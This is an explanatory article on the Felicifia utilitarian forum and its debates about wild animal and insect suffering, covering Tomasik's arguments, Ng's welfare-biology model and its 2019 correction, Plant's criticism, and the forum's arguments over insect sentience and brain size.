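# Wild animal and insect suffering on the Felicifia forum

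## What was Felicifia, and who was Alan Dawrst?

Felicifia was an online forum for utilitarians, people who judge an act by its effect on everyone's total wellbeing. It was active from 2006 to the mid-2010s. Members discussed charity, careers and the far future of humanity. They also often discussed how wild animals suffer from hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predators, a subject that most philosophers and animal charities of the time did not address. According to the EA Forum's entry *Felicifia*, wild animal welfare was one of several ideas from the forum's threads that later became central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good.

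The member who pressed the subject hardest wrote as Alan Dawrst, a pen name of Brian Tomasik. Tomasik is an American essayist who earned a computer science degree in 2009. According to the article *Brian Tomasik* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he no longer uses the pseudonym.

### From a blog to an archive

Seth Baum, then studying electrical engineering in Boston, started Felicifia as a personal blog. The first post, published on 3 September 2006 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Felicifia*, explained that the name comes from the felicific calculus, a method that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham sketched in 1789 for adding up the pleasure and pain an act produces. BLTC Research's *Hedonic Calculus* lists the things Bentham wanted to measure as intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, the chance that a pleasure or pain leads to more of the same, the chance that it leads to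 its opposite, and the number of persons it reaches. The argument for worrying about insects is more or less based on multiplying certainty by number.

Late in 2006 Baum moved to a site where other people could post too, though histories differ slightly on this. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022), a former member's account, treats everything before 2008 as Baum's blog. But early in 2007 Baum was already advertising an "online utilitarianism community" on Daily Kos, an American political site, and describing it as young and small. Baum listed the most important issues as global poverty, climate change, existential risk (roughly, threats to the survival of humanity) and animal welfare, particularly that of livestock, but did not include wild animals.

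By August 2008 few people were posting, and Baum asked members what should become of the site. That autumn Ryan Carey, who had just started medical school, and Sasha Cooper opened a new forum on different software. Carey (2012), in *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close*, recalled that Baum had wanted "a couple of young upstarts" to take over. He names the other upstart only by the handle Arepo, who is evidently Cooper. James Evans gave technical support, and the British philosopher David Pearce provided the servers. Carey's and Cooper's user accounts date from 5 October 2008, and Tomasik's from 28 October. Baum's site is now called Old Felicifia, and "Felicifia" alone means the 2008 forum.

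The forum was never large. Tomasik's account ended with 1,130 posts, Arepo's with 1,065, and those of DanielLC and Carey with about 700 each. Many members were students, and Carey said that advising them on which degree to choose was one of the pleasures of the job. Arepo remarked in 2012 that the forum needed little management and had not had "a single flame war" since it opened.

By then Felicifia was losing people to Facebook, and Anthis places the move to social media around 2011 and 2012. Carey left in October 2012, and Peter Hurford, then at Denison University in Ohio, became the main administrator. In October 2014, Hurford announced that Felicifia was taking no new members. The site went offline in 2018, according to Anthis. On 30 May 2020, Louis Francini announced a complete archive of the 2008 forum, which is where people read it today.

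### Utilitarianism and expected value

On Daily Kos, Baum reached utilitarianism in three steps: happiness is good, more happiness is better, and the most happiness is best. This reasoning doesn't depend on species or blame. If a fish can suffer, its suffering counts toward the total. A parasite that eats a fish alive does as much harm as a person who inflicts the same pain, so a utilitarian has the same reason to want to stop either one.

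Since nobody knows for certain what an act will bring about, utilitarians work with expected value. They take each possible outcome, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose a donor can either spare 100 animals an injury for certain, or pay for research that has a one in a hundred chance of sparing a million. The first option spares 100 animals, and the second spares an average of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. A strict utilitarian would pay for the research, even though it has a 99% chance of failing.

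Tomasik made his case in October 2008, when a blog called The Hoover Hog interviewed him as Alan Dawrst. The first reader comment is dated 30 October, two days after Tomasik registered at Felicifia. He began with the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond, but changed it to 15 children. He said he would not stop to ask whether a universal moral law commanded a rescue; he would think that in their position he wouldn't want to drown. He compared the world to a big pond, with billions of people in poverty or sickness, billions of animals on factory farms, and orders of magnitude more animals in the wild.

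Tomasik chose to work on problems that other people neglected. He told The Hoover Hog that such problems are like undervalued securities. Investors buy cheap shares until they are no longer cheap, but hardly anyone looks for the most effective ways to prevent suffering, especially those with a small probability of an enormous payoff, so good opportunities remain. He also blamed scope insensitivity, because preventing a thousand times as much suffering does not feel a thousand times as good. Insects were his chief example, since there are so many that even a modest chance that they suffer gives a vast expected total. When the interviewer remarked that most entomologists think insect suffering impossible or very improbable, Tomasik replied that he wore a seatbelt even though he was 99.98% sure he would not have an accident on his next trip.

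The interviewer raised a well-known problem for this way of reasoning, a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, posed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something unimaginably bad if the victim refuses. If the threat is big enough, even a minute probability that it is real makes paying the better bet. Tomasik said he would hand over the five dollars if an accurate set of probabilities favoured doing so. A reader who commented as Sister Y raised a different objection. She argued that calculating utilities takes resources, and deciding how many to devote to the calculation takes more, so a utilitarian eventually has to rely on estimates and intuitions.

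Both complaints are weaker against Tomasik's concern for mice and songbirds than against his concern for insects. Few people doubt that a mouse feels pain, so the case for helping mice doesn't depend on a tiny probability. The complaints are strong again when the proposal is to work now on technologies that might relieve animals' suffering in the distant future.

### The essays of Alan Dawrst

By the time of the interview, Tomasik had been collecting essays for three years. According to the history on his site, Reducing Suffering, he wrote to Pearce in June 2006 to ask about Pearce's plan to abolish suffering, and Pearce replied by asking how he could encourage Tomasik to get a website, then reserved an address for one.

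By his own description, he was then a very ordinary utilitarian in Singer's mould, who thought that creating new happy beings was a moral priority. During 2006 he came to feel that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of something like torture. In 2008 he retitled the site from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". This shift is relevant to everything he wrote about nature. Someone who gives extreme suffering extra weight will conclude more readily than an even-handed utilitarian that wild lives are net negative, or contain more suffering than happiness, even if the two agree on every fact about the animals.

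In the interview, Tomasik offered several guesses about why so few people worried about wild animal suffering. People rarely think about it. Those who do tend to dismiss it because cruelty is part of nature, though they do not dismiss cancer, which is also natural. Animal advocates have a tactical reason to avoid the subject, because meat-eaters bring up wild animals to make concern for any animal look absurd. And some people think morality is about not doing wrong themselves, whereas he thought it was about fixing problems, starting with the biggest.

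His main statement, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, followed in July 2009. The essay is now on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing future suffering. An earlier version was titled "The Predominance of Wild-Animal Suffering over Happiness: An Open Problem", and companion essays from the same year covered the number of wild animals, insect pain and less painful insecticides. The essay discusses predation, infection, winter and drought, then the small species whose young die in great numbers within days or weeks. Tomasik wanted activists to spread concern for wild animals among other activists, academics and scientists, both to get research started and to keep later generations with far stronger technology from multiplying the problem, for instance by seeding other planets with life. He did not ask anyone to start rearranging ecosystems.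 He advised sympathisers to post on animal-rights forums and comment on blogs, much as he was doing at Felicifia.

Reducing Suffering's short pamphlet *Most of the world's animal suffering occurs in nature* (2014) summarizes the case. In it, Tomasik compares roughly 24 billion land animals on farms with hundreds of billions of wild vertebrates, advises against "policing" nature, and asks for research into which animals are sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. The 2014 date is misleading. Tomasik moved his site to a new address that autumn, but the pamphlet puts the human population at 6.7 billion, which fits about 2008, and its references are to essays by "Dawrst, Alan".

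In March 2010, spindoctor (2010) wrote on the forum, in *Lobby group for wild animal suffering?*, that a couple of pages by Dawrst had been enough to convince them, though they were already a utilitarian and strongly in favour of animal rights. In the same post, spindoctor guessed that fewer than 100 people, and possibly fewer than 50, were then committed to spreading the idea.

### What others had already written

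Tomasik was not the first to raise the question. In 1973 a reader of the *New York Review of Books*, David Rosinger of Atlanta, asked whether people have a duty to stop lions from killing gazelles. Singer replied in Rosinger and Singer (1973), *Food for Thought*, that in practice people should leave wildlife alone, because their record of reshaping nature for their own ends suggested that they would add to the suffering. In theory, he thought it would be right to interfere if people could be reasonably certain that doing so would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run. Singer said that this theoretical claim followed from his general moral views and not from animal liberation as such. A believer in natural rights could care about animals equally and still hold that humans have no right to impose their designs on other species.

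Tomasik quoted this reply in the interview and in the 2009 essay. He accepted the warning about ecological blunders, but thought that research could be useful long before anyone was able to act. He also borrowed the economist Tyler Cowen's point that humans already alter the lives of wild animals, whether they mean to or not.

Two works from 1995 went further than Singer had. In *The hedonistic imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eventually remove unpleasant experience from the whole living world. In *Towards welfare biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed welfare biology, a new science that would study living things and their net happiness. He also offered a first argument that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. In *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, an interview on Tomasik's site, Ng said this paper had more potential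 to reduce suffering than all his contributions to economics combined.

A few others had also written about wild animal suffering. The notes to the 2009 essay list papers on predation from 1984 onward, and the essay quotes the philosopher Mark Sagoff, who wrote in 1984 that the misery of animals in nature makes every other form of suffering pale. Singer had answered a letter-writer's hypothetical question, and Ng had outlined a science for others to develop. Tomasik, by contrast, told animal advocates that wild animal suffering should already be one of their top priorities.

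### Reading the archive

The archive shows the forum as it stood at the end, and the software evidently attached the latest account details to old posts. Tomasik's posts appear under his real name from the beginning, although the members answering them knew him as Alan. In the March 2010 thread, spindoctor refers to "Alan Dawrst", and Arepo mentions the probabilities that "Alan" would guess. By October 2012 Carey was thanking "Brian Tomasik", so the name changed sometime between those dates. Hurford's offer to help run the site, also from October 2012, already has "Felicifia Head Admin" in the signature.

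A post may also contain text written after its date. In *Sentience and brain size*, posted on 5 May 2009, Tomasik (2009) asked whether animals with smaller brains suffer less intensely. In June 2012 he added a note above the original text, saying that he had been confused about consciousness when he wrote it and setting out a revised position. In August 2013 he added a link to a newer essay above that note. He dated these additions and marked where the old text begins, but other edits may not be marked so clearly. The best way to check a doubtful passage is to see whether another member quoted it in a reply at the time. The 2009 essay needs the same caution, since Tomasik last edited it in May 2020 and it includes a note about a 2019 correction to Ng's argument.

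Tomasik worried about losing the forum well before it went offline. In February 2012, he pointed out in *Felicifia backups* that the Internet Archive had copied the site only six times in the previous year. He asked about backups again in April, when Carey backed up the database.

Old Felicifia fared worse. Baum had kept the files, and Evans helped bring the site back online for a while, but some links were broken because nobody had saved the whole site, according to commenters on *Felicifia*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. A simplified archive of what remains dates from 2018, as does Tomasik's *History of Old Felicifia*. No readable thread about wild animals has turned up from those first two years, so the debate can only be followed from the 2008 forum onward.

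## Do wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness?

Tomasik thought that wild animals' lives probably contain more suffering than happiness, mainly because most animals die very young. He argued this in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*. The Center on Long-Term Risk hosts it, and a journal published a revised version in 2015. Other Felicifia members questioned his argument on several grounds, and the debate has continued since the forum closed.

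### The argument from numbers of young

Most wild animals are small. Tomasik pointed out that ants, tiny fish and copepods (minute crustaceans) far outnumber the lions and gazelles people tend to picture when they think of wildlife. Small animals also tend to have many more young than can survive. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, and a scallop about 2 million. If a population stays roughly the same size, on average only one offspring per parent survives to breed. The rest die of hunger, disease or predation, most of them within days or weeks.

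An animal that dies at a few days old has had little time to enjoy anything, and its death may hurt a great deal. Tomasik concluded that such lives contain more suffering than happiness, and that there are enough of them to make the total for nature as a whole negative too. His argument does not depend on large animals such as zebras being unhappy, and he allowed that they may have decent lives. Biologists have traditionally called having many young and losing most of them r-selection, and having few young and looking after them, as humans do, K-selection.

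An illustration with invented numbers shows what the conclusion depends on. A pair of fish has 1,000 young, of which 2 survive to breed and 998 die early. Let H be the net happiness in a survivor's whole life, and d the net suffering in a life that ends early. The total for the brood is

2H − 998d

which is negative unless H is more than 499 times d. Suppose that survivors live for two years, or 730 days, and that an ordinary day is slightly pleasant. If an early death is as bad as one of those days is good, H is 730 times d and the total is positive. If it is as bad as two of those days, H is only 365 times d and the total is negative.

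Nobody has measured the ratio of suffering to happiness for any wild species. *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (Veit, 2025) describes how scientific interest in what animals feel has risen and fallen. Charles Darwin devoted a book to the emotions of humans and animals in 1872. The subject then received very little attention in the heyday of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only outward behaviour, but interest has grown again in recent decades.

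The number of young that can feel anything when they die is also uncertain, because many die as eggs or barely formed larvae. Tomasik cited a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority, which found that most fish and amphibians are poorly developed at hatching, but that those that hatch well developed may have been capable of awareness for some time before. He inferred that a "nontrivial fraction" of the young are conscious when they die. If one in ten of the young that die in the illustration were conscious at death, a survivor's happiness would need to be only about 50 times the harm of an early death, instead of 499.

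### Objections on the forum

In March 2010, in spindoctor's thread about a lobby group, Arepo mentioned a paper arguing that animals stay close to neutral because feeling happy or sad uses energy. Arepo, who was discussing cattle, reasoned that if a cow standing in a field feels almost nothing either way, a frightening death could easily outweigh everything it felt before. Tomasik later made a similar point about beetle larvae, whose lives may stay near neutral until they die.

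In *feasability of the abolition of wild animal suffering?*, Ruairi (2011) saw no evidence that life in nature was so bad, because an animal generally suffers briefly before dying. Another member, Hedonic Treader, replied the next day that starvation, dehydration, cold and parasites kill slowly, and that such deaths are common.

In October 2011, LadyMorgana passed on an argument from an acquaintance, Jasper Sky, that adrenaline greatly reduces suffering. This makes evolutionary sense, because an animal paralysed by pain cannot escape. Prey may therefore suffer less during a chase than people assume. Hunger and disease often kill indirectly, by making an animal easy for predators to catch, so adrenaline could reduce suffering in many of those deaths too.

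Tomasik called this a good point and added that endorphins, the body's own painkillers, might also help. But he saw a difficulty in LadyMorgana's other point, that extreme suffering after an escape would make sense as a deterrent. He listed research showing something like post-traumatic stress in mice and rats after exposure to a predator. The 2015 version of his essay describes an experiment in which mice exposed to a cat still did worse on memory tests about four weeks later. He also returned to the young that predators eat soon after birth, and found it hard to imagine that happiness could outweigh their deaths. Adrenaline might make d smaller, but nobody in the thread could say by how much.

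In March 2013 Tomasik passed on the opinion of a friend of a friend that small fish swallowed alive by a larger fish on their first day would have decent lives until then and deaths that were not too painful. Tomasik replied that he would rather not exist than live for a day and be swallowed. He described teeth grinding bones and organs, and digestive juices eating into flesh. He said that predators often take several minutes to kill, and that many more small fish die of disease or hunger. He thought people were confusing the sadness of dying before one's time with the pain of dying. A fish with a short natural lifespan may lose little time, but that doesn't make its death hurt less. He said he didn't know at what point a young fish becomes conscious.

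Hedonic Treader suggested a biological reason why short-lived animals might feel less pain. Pain teaches an animal what to avoid, but an animal with a short life has little time to benefit from learning this, and simple reflexes could partly serve the same purpose. Fear would also hinder a species that has to breed quickly, and such a species can survive losing many individuals early.

Tomasik doubted that the argument showed that a given pain is milder in short-lived animals. He thought it might show instead that they feel pain on fewer occasions or are not sentient at all. He judged the intensity of an experience relative to the range of experiences that the animal can have, so a fly's worst pain counted as extreme for the fly. He also thought the evolutionary reasoning could support the opposite conclusion. Natural selection might limit pain in long-lived animals because trauma would disable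 them later in life, and short-lived animals would not need that limit.

That July he posted the summary of a new essay, "Fitness Considerations for the Suffering of Short-Lived Animals", prompted by Hedonic Treader's comment. In it he accepted that evolution should make short-lived animals more reckless. This could mean that they feel less fear and perhaps less pain, or that they feel more pleasure when they succeed. Either possibility weakens the case for net negative lives, because less pain lowers d and more pleasure raises H. He thought evolutionary reasoning alone could not settle how their feelings compare with those of long-lived animals, but he counted their smaller need to learn as weak evidence that they are less likely to be sentient.

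In July 2011, Tomasik wrote that technologies to help wild animals would be important even if nature were a nice place to live on balance, because wild lives would still contain a lot of suffering. In an email he posted in December 2012, he said that a positive balance would leave "TONS of room for improvement". Such a balance would change his mind about some policies, such as reducing habitat, but he would still want people to help wild animals and avoid spreading them to other planets. The balance is therefore crucial for deciding whether there should be fewer wild animals, but much less important for deciding whether to treat a disease.

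### Ng's model and the error in it

Arepo could not remember who had written the paper about energy. In April 2010, Tomasik identified it as Ng's *Towards welfare biology* and said it also argued that suffering outweighs happiness in the wild, because so many more young die than survive. Both claims are in the same part of the paper, and Ng supported the one about suffering in two ways.

Ng first argued informally, much as Tomasik did later, that an animal probably has a net negative life if it starves or if a predator catches it before it has mated, and that most animals die in these ways. He then gave an example in which each adult has ten young and three survive. A survivor's life is worth 2 units of welfare and any other life −1, so the ten lives total 6 − 7 = −1. If each adult had only five young and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. Ng made up these values to show that a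 species can grow quickly while its total welfare falls. With 2.5 units for each survivor, the ten lives would total +0.5.

The other support was a mathematical model. Ng asked why animals suffer at all, when a little pleasure for failure and a lot for success could have steered them just as well. His answer was that feelings use up the body's resources, and each extra unit of feeling uses more than the one before. Combining moderate pleasure with moderate pain therefore takes fewer resources than producing one enormous pleasure. Ng also used this to explain why animals feel neutral most of the time, which is the claim Arepo had remembered.

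In the model, n animals fail to breed for each one that succeeds. The successful animal gets enjoyment E at a cost of C_E, and each failing animal gets suffering S at a cost of C_S. Natural selection favours the widest gap between success and failure, E + S, that a fixed budget of C_E + nC_S can pay for. The gap is widest when

n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where the primes stand for the extra feeling that a little more spending would produce. Since n animals fail, each unit spent on a failing animal's suffering uses up n units of the budget. The result is that a failing animal suffers less than a successful one enjoys itself, and the difference grows as failure becomes more common. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species.

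The total then depends on whether this smaller suffering, multiplied by n, still exceeds the enjoyment of the one success. Ng concluded from a diagram that it does if the curves relating cost to feeling are concave (rising more and more slowly) and the same for pleasure and pain. He called this result the Buddhist Premise.

Ng's two conditions don't imply that suffering exceeds enjoyment. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) gives a counterexample in which feeling grows as the three-quarters power of cost. This curve meets both conditions, but enjoyment exceeds suffering, as it does for any power above one half. The table shows the calculation for a species in which eight animals fail for each one that succeeds.

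| Feeling produced by cost C | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the eight failures | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the power ¼ | 2S | 8S | Four times as much suffering |
| C to the power ½ | 8S | 8S | Equal |
| C to the power ¾ | 512S | 8S | 64 times as much enjoyment |

Suffering is certain to outweigh enjoyment only if the square of the curve is also concave, and Groff and Ng knew of no biological evidence on that. They also tried a logarithmic curve, because people perceive many differences in proportion to size. For example, the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres is about as noticeable as the difference between lines of 100 and 110. On this curve, animals with more intense experiences tend to suffer more relative to their enjoyment. A higher failure rate can shift the balance either way.

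This correction removed Ng's proof but left his informal argument, which is the one Tomasik had cited on the forum. It also weakened that argument by giving a reason why animals that usually die young might suffer less when they do. Groff and Ng recommended that writers on the subject become more agnostic, and they listed a 2009 essay by "Dawrst" among the works that had relied on the 1995 paper. In *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), Groff, writing as Freitas-Groff, observed that few people repeat Ng's technical argument, but many support the claim that suffering predominates by citing several sources that all cite Ng. Wild Animal Initiative, a research organisation in the field, also publicised the correction in *Correcting a model on the balance of suffering in nature* (2019) and said that the balance could go either way.

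### Later criticism

Tomasik had already faced a more general challenge around the end of 2016, when the philosopher Michael Plant posted a long reply to him on the EA Forum, *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*. Plant argued that nobody could show that wild animals have bad lives, but he did not claim that they have good ones.

One of Plant's complaints was that Tomasik dwelt on deaths and neglected ordinary days. Tomasik's essay describes a zebra that takes five or six minutes to die in a lion's jaws, but a zebra can live for 25 years. Plant calculated that each minute of dying would have to be 2,190,000 times as bad as an average minute was good for the death to outweigh the life. He had meant to exclude sleep but didn't; excluding it lowers the figure to 1,460,000. The same calculation for a fish that lives for one day and takes ten minutes to die gives only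 about 143. The objection is therefore strong for zebras but much weaker for the short-lived animals on which Tomasik's total mostly depends.

Plant separately accused Tomasik of a bait and switch, for using the zebra to persuade readers that animals suffer terribly and then relying on insects and fish for the numbers, although their nervous systems are very different. He also thought it was a mistake to ask whether a person would like to be an insect, since not wanting to be a rock star is no evidence that rock stars are miserable. This counts against Tomasik's reply about the day-old fish, which rested on what Tomasik himself would prefer.

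Plant's main point was that two people who agree on all the biology can still disagree about whether a zebra's pains outweigh its pleasures, and they have no way to check, as they could by weighing two containers to see which holds more water. Tomasik answered that he did not believe there was an objective fact about how intense an experience is, or how to compare pleasures with pains. People therefore have to choose a measure, which he regarded as a moral choice. Plant replied that this undermined the original claim, since without such a fact it makes no sense to say that nature contains more suffering than happiness. Plant was right that Tomasik's essay reads as a statement of fact. On Tomasik's later view, the claim can only mean that suffering predominates according to the measures he finds most reasonable, and he gives extreme suffering unusual weight.

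"Unprovable" may still be too strong for parts of the question, since biologists can find out how many young hatch, when they die, what kills them and how long it takes. Some researchers have criticised sorting species into r-selected and K-selected because most species fit neither type well. Having many young does not mean that adults have short lives, or that most deaths come at the youngest ages. In a stable population, nearly all the young of a prolific species must die before they reproduce, but it matters a good deal whether they die as eggs or after months of feeding and growing.

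People have tried to estimate the total despite the missing data. In August 2025 a contributor to the EA Forum estimated that fish spend about 1.8 times as long dying young as living as adults, after allowing for the chance that each is conscious. The estimate assumes roughly 1,000 well-developed larvae for each adult that breeds, and a full day for each larva to die. If they took half a day, the figure would be about 0.9. The same contributor had little trust in evolutionary models and preferred to look at dying fish, which behave as if they were in intense pain. Groff has agreed that his own argument is very speculative. Others answered with a version of Hedonic Treader's 2013 argument that, for an animal with very poor odds of survival, one good meal may be worth risking a serious injury, so its pleasures could be stronger, compared with its pains, than a human's.

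The argument turned to insects in the spring of 2026, and two contributors compared how much pain they would weigh against a day of healthy life. One had equated the day with one second of excruciating pain, while the other would have accepted ten minutes, or 600 times as much. Although both are human and could explain their answers to each other, they differed by more than the factor of 499 that decides the example of the 1,000 young fish.

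## Can insects suffer, and how much would it count?

Insects are so numerous that they can dominate any estimate of suffering in nature, but only if they feel something. The question came up at Felicifia in April 2010, after a member who wanted to replace meat with insects bought some crickets at a pet shop. The only convenient way to kill them seemed to be 15 minutes in a freezer, and biznor (2010), in *Do insects feel pain?*, asked whether that would be cruel.

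biznor had found an answer on a website where experts reply to the public. Its author stated that insects have no nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli, and therefore feel no pain. The author also described what happens when someone holds an insect gently by the leg. It struggles violently, but if the person snaps the leg off, it stops struggling and "calmly limps away". biznor found the argument convincing but thought the author a little too confident.

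### Nociception and pain

Tomasik objected to the claim about nociceptors and quoted at length from *A Question of Pain in Invertebrates*, a review by Jane Smith. Leeches have nerve cells that fire specifically when something pinches, squeezes or cuts the body wall. Land snails on a hot plate at 40°C take longer to lift their foot after a dose of morphine, and naloxone, a drug that blocks morphine, cancels the effect. Opiates and their blockers also changed how mantis shrimps, honeybees and praying mantises responded to harmful stimuli.

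The nociceptors in this extract belonged to leeches, so they did not refute a claim about insects. Biologists have since refuted the claim by finding a variety of nociceptors in insects, according to Faunalytics' *It’s Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don’t Feel Pain*. They have also found that insects lack opioid receptors, which weakens Smith's evidence from honeybees and mantises.

Having nociceptors shows that an animal can detect damage, but not that the damage feels bad. A person who touches a hot pan pulls away by reflex before feeling pain. Tomasik gave the example of a patient under general anaesthetic, whose body still responds to injury. He did not care about those responses because he assumed the patient felt nothing. DanielLC replied that patients remember no pain afterwards, which is not quite the same as having felt none.

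A better argument against insect pain is that some insects seem unaffected by severe injury. In August 2011, Ruairi asked in *pesticides and the possibility of insect suffering* why some insects go on eating while something eats them. Tomasik called this one of the best arguments he had heard against insect suffering. He quoted a paper by Jennifer Mather, who wrote that insects can walk normally with a couple of legs broken off and seem unconcerned while a parasite consumes them from inside. But when a friend of Mather's spilled a drop of acetone on an ant, the ant recoiled and tried to wipe it off. Insects may be sensitive to some kinds of damage and not to others, just as radiation can kill a person who feels nothing at the time. Some of the stories are also selective. Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* objects that people love to tell of male mantises that go on mating while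 the female eats them, but ignore how often males fight fiercely to get away.

Under DanielLC's simpler test, an insect that can learn can feel pain, because pain is whatever punishes an animal and so changes its behaviour. Ruairi put this to the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who guessed that pain requires a cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, and pointed out that even computer programs can "learn". DanielLC did not think this ruled out pain, and cited the computer game Creatures, in which animals called norns learn what will get them slapped. Some people oppose torturing norns in case they really feel it.

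Ruairi later found stronger evidence in Robert Elwood's experiments on hermit crabs. A crab given an electric shock was more likely to leave a shell of a kind it liked less, and much less likely to leave if it could smell a predator. A reflex would not depend on the shell or the predator. However, norns also weigh their drives against each other, so anyone who is sure that norns feel nothing would need more evidence to believe that crabs feel something.

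### Less painful insecticides

In his 2008 interview with The Hoover Hog, Tomasik suggested that animal charities could pay farmers to switch to insecticides that act faster and hurt less. He thought this could compete with handing out leaflets about factory farming, though he did not necessarily think it was the best use of money. Ruairi's thread on pesticides was mostly about whether insects feel pain at all. The case for humane insecticides came up in biznor's thread in December 2011, when Tomasik posted a conversation with the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood about which methods are least painful.

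Ruairi raised the difficulty that vegetarians who heard that insecticides hurt insects would answer that they bought organic food, and would call it natural if predators ate the insects instead. Tomasik said this was possibly his biggest worry about the cause. He thought that most insects' lives were probably not worth living, so insecticides might do some good by preventing them, and that many of the biological controls used in organic farming were "pretty grisly". To kill biznor's crickets, Tomasik recommended crushing them as quickly as possible, and DanielLC recommended a jar of nitrogen.

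### A billion billion insects

Tomasik told The Hoover Hog that there are about 10¹⁸ insects, a billion billion. Even if the chance that they are sentient is only one in a million, the expected number of sufferers is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹²

or a trillion, about 150 times the human population at the time. His own probability was about 0.2, which gives 2 × 10¹⁷. These figures are averages over two very different possibilities. If insects are all alike in this respect, then either all 10¹⁸ can suffer or none can.

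The calculation also leaves out how much each insect suffers. In the thread on brain size that he started in May 2009, Tomasik added a moral weight, meaning how much one animal's suffering counts beside a human's. If insects have a 0.1 chance of being sentient and suffer a thousandth as intensely as humans, then

10¹⁸ × 0.1 × 0.001 = 10¹⁴

so insects count for as much as 10¹⁴ humans, or 10,000 times the 10¹⁰ people he allowed for.

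He then argued against relying on a single guess like one thousandth. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that insects, if they are sentient, suffer at least half as much as humans. That possibility alone adds at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the expected ratio, and the other possibilities can only raise it. The total is then at least 10¹⁸ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10¹⁶, a hundred times the previous figure. He called 0.1 an upper bound, but it is a lower bound, which strengthens his point.

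In spindoctor's thread in March 2010, Arepo was not convinced that the total had to be large. Arepo thought each insect might feel anything from so little that all insects together feel less than one vole, to as much as a person, and that larger amounts should be given lower probabilities. Arepo therefore concluded that insect suffering was "worth considering, but not worth treating as a black hole for resources".

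This is a sound objection to assuming that a big enough number always decides the matter. But it works only if the probability falls faster than the amount of suffering rises. With 10¹⁸ insects, the possibility that each suffers as much as a person outweighs 10¹⁰ humans by itself unless its probability is below one in a hundred million. Arepo doubted that insects suffer because they do not seem to do anything complex enough to need emotions, which may justify a low probability, but hardly one that low.

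A member called Jonatas showed in November 2012 how much can depend on an unlikely possibility. Jonatas gave a 95% chance that feeling scales with the number of neurons in the cortex, and a 5% chance that it is equally intense in all animals. A mouse has about 4 million such neurons and a human 11.5 billion, so the mouse's expected weight is

0.95 × (4 million ÷ 11.5 billion) + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

or a twentieth of a human's. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance. A fruit fly, with perhaps 100,000 neurons in total, also comes out at a twentieth. Jonatas thought it ludicrous that a fly could feel as much as a person and suggested that animals below some minimum size feel nothing. Tomasik put the chance that brain size makes no such difference at about 50%.

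### Does a bigger brain suffer more?

Several people had suggested to Tomasik that suffering grows with brain size, and he saw some reasons to agree. The brain devotes more neurons to the hands than to the back, and the hands are more sensitive. Painkillers work by reducing the number of pain signals. He also considered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a conscious computer. Someone slides an insulator down the middle of each wire and then moves the two halves apart. Two computers now have the experience, though only the position of the parts has changed. It seems to follow that the original, with its thicker wires, already contained twice as much experience as either of the two.

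But men have larger brains than women, and whales have larger brains than either, and few people would conclude that a man's pain matters more than a woman's. If consciousness depends on running the right process, the size of the brain running it may not matter. Pearce added that stimulating tiny areas of the brain can be agonising or delightful, while stimulating large parts of it produces very little feeling. Carl Shulman, another member, later pointed out that the areas most involved in pleasure may be about 1,000 times larger in humans than in rodents, while a human brain is 600 to 700 times the size of a rat's. If so, counting only those areas would not give rats more weight relative to humans.

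DanielLC's objection was a more awkward one for counting insects equally. If a brain as small as an insect's can be as conscious as a human's, then a piece of human brain the same size probably can be too. A human head might then contain about a million sufferers. Tomasik replied that a piece of a brain may not run the whole process needed for consciousness, just as no single routine that helps a computer open a file could open it alone. Shulman answered with split-brain patients, in whom the two halves of the brain are largely disconnected. Each half can notice and react to things, although usually only one can speak. Each receives about half the pain signals and treats them as just as important. Tomasik conceded that if processes below the level of speech matter, this was "a pretty knock-down argument for brain weighting".

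If animals were weighted by neuron count, insects would still outweigh humans in total. With 10⁵ neurons each, 10¹⁸ insects have 10²³ neurons, against about 10²¹ for all humans. The ratio is 100 to 1 by neurons, compared with 100 million to 1 by headcount.

Tomasik changed his mind more than once about how brain size affects the amount of suffering. In October 2010 he thought he would probably give more weight to larger brains, because of Bostrom's argument. By February 2012 he leaned towards the view that dividing the same tissue between two brains doubles the suffering. In a June 2012 note he said he was uncertain, but he stressed that a mind's experience is unified. A pinprick might activate more nerve tissue in him than a fatal shock does in a fruit fly, but only the fly would be overwhelmed.

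By then he also believed that the intensity of an experience is not an objective fact, a view he later defended against Plant. In May 2013 he said that no other question left him with so much moral uncertainty. He was troubled by slime moulds, whose cells live separately when food is plentiful and move as one body when it is scarce. If they were sentient, counting each organism equally would mean that their suffering shrank whenever they joined up.

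### The odds of being human

DanielLC also argued that if insects are conscious, almost every conscious being is an insect, so it is very surprising to find oneself a human. This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers.

Leaving other animals aside, someone picked at random from 10¹⁸ insects and 10¹⁰ humans has about a one in 10⁸ chance of being human. If only humans are observers, the chance is 1. Starting from Tomasik's probability of 0.2, the chance that insects are conscious then falls to

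(0.2 × 10⁻⁸) ÷ (0.2 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.8) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

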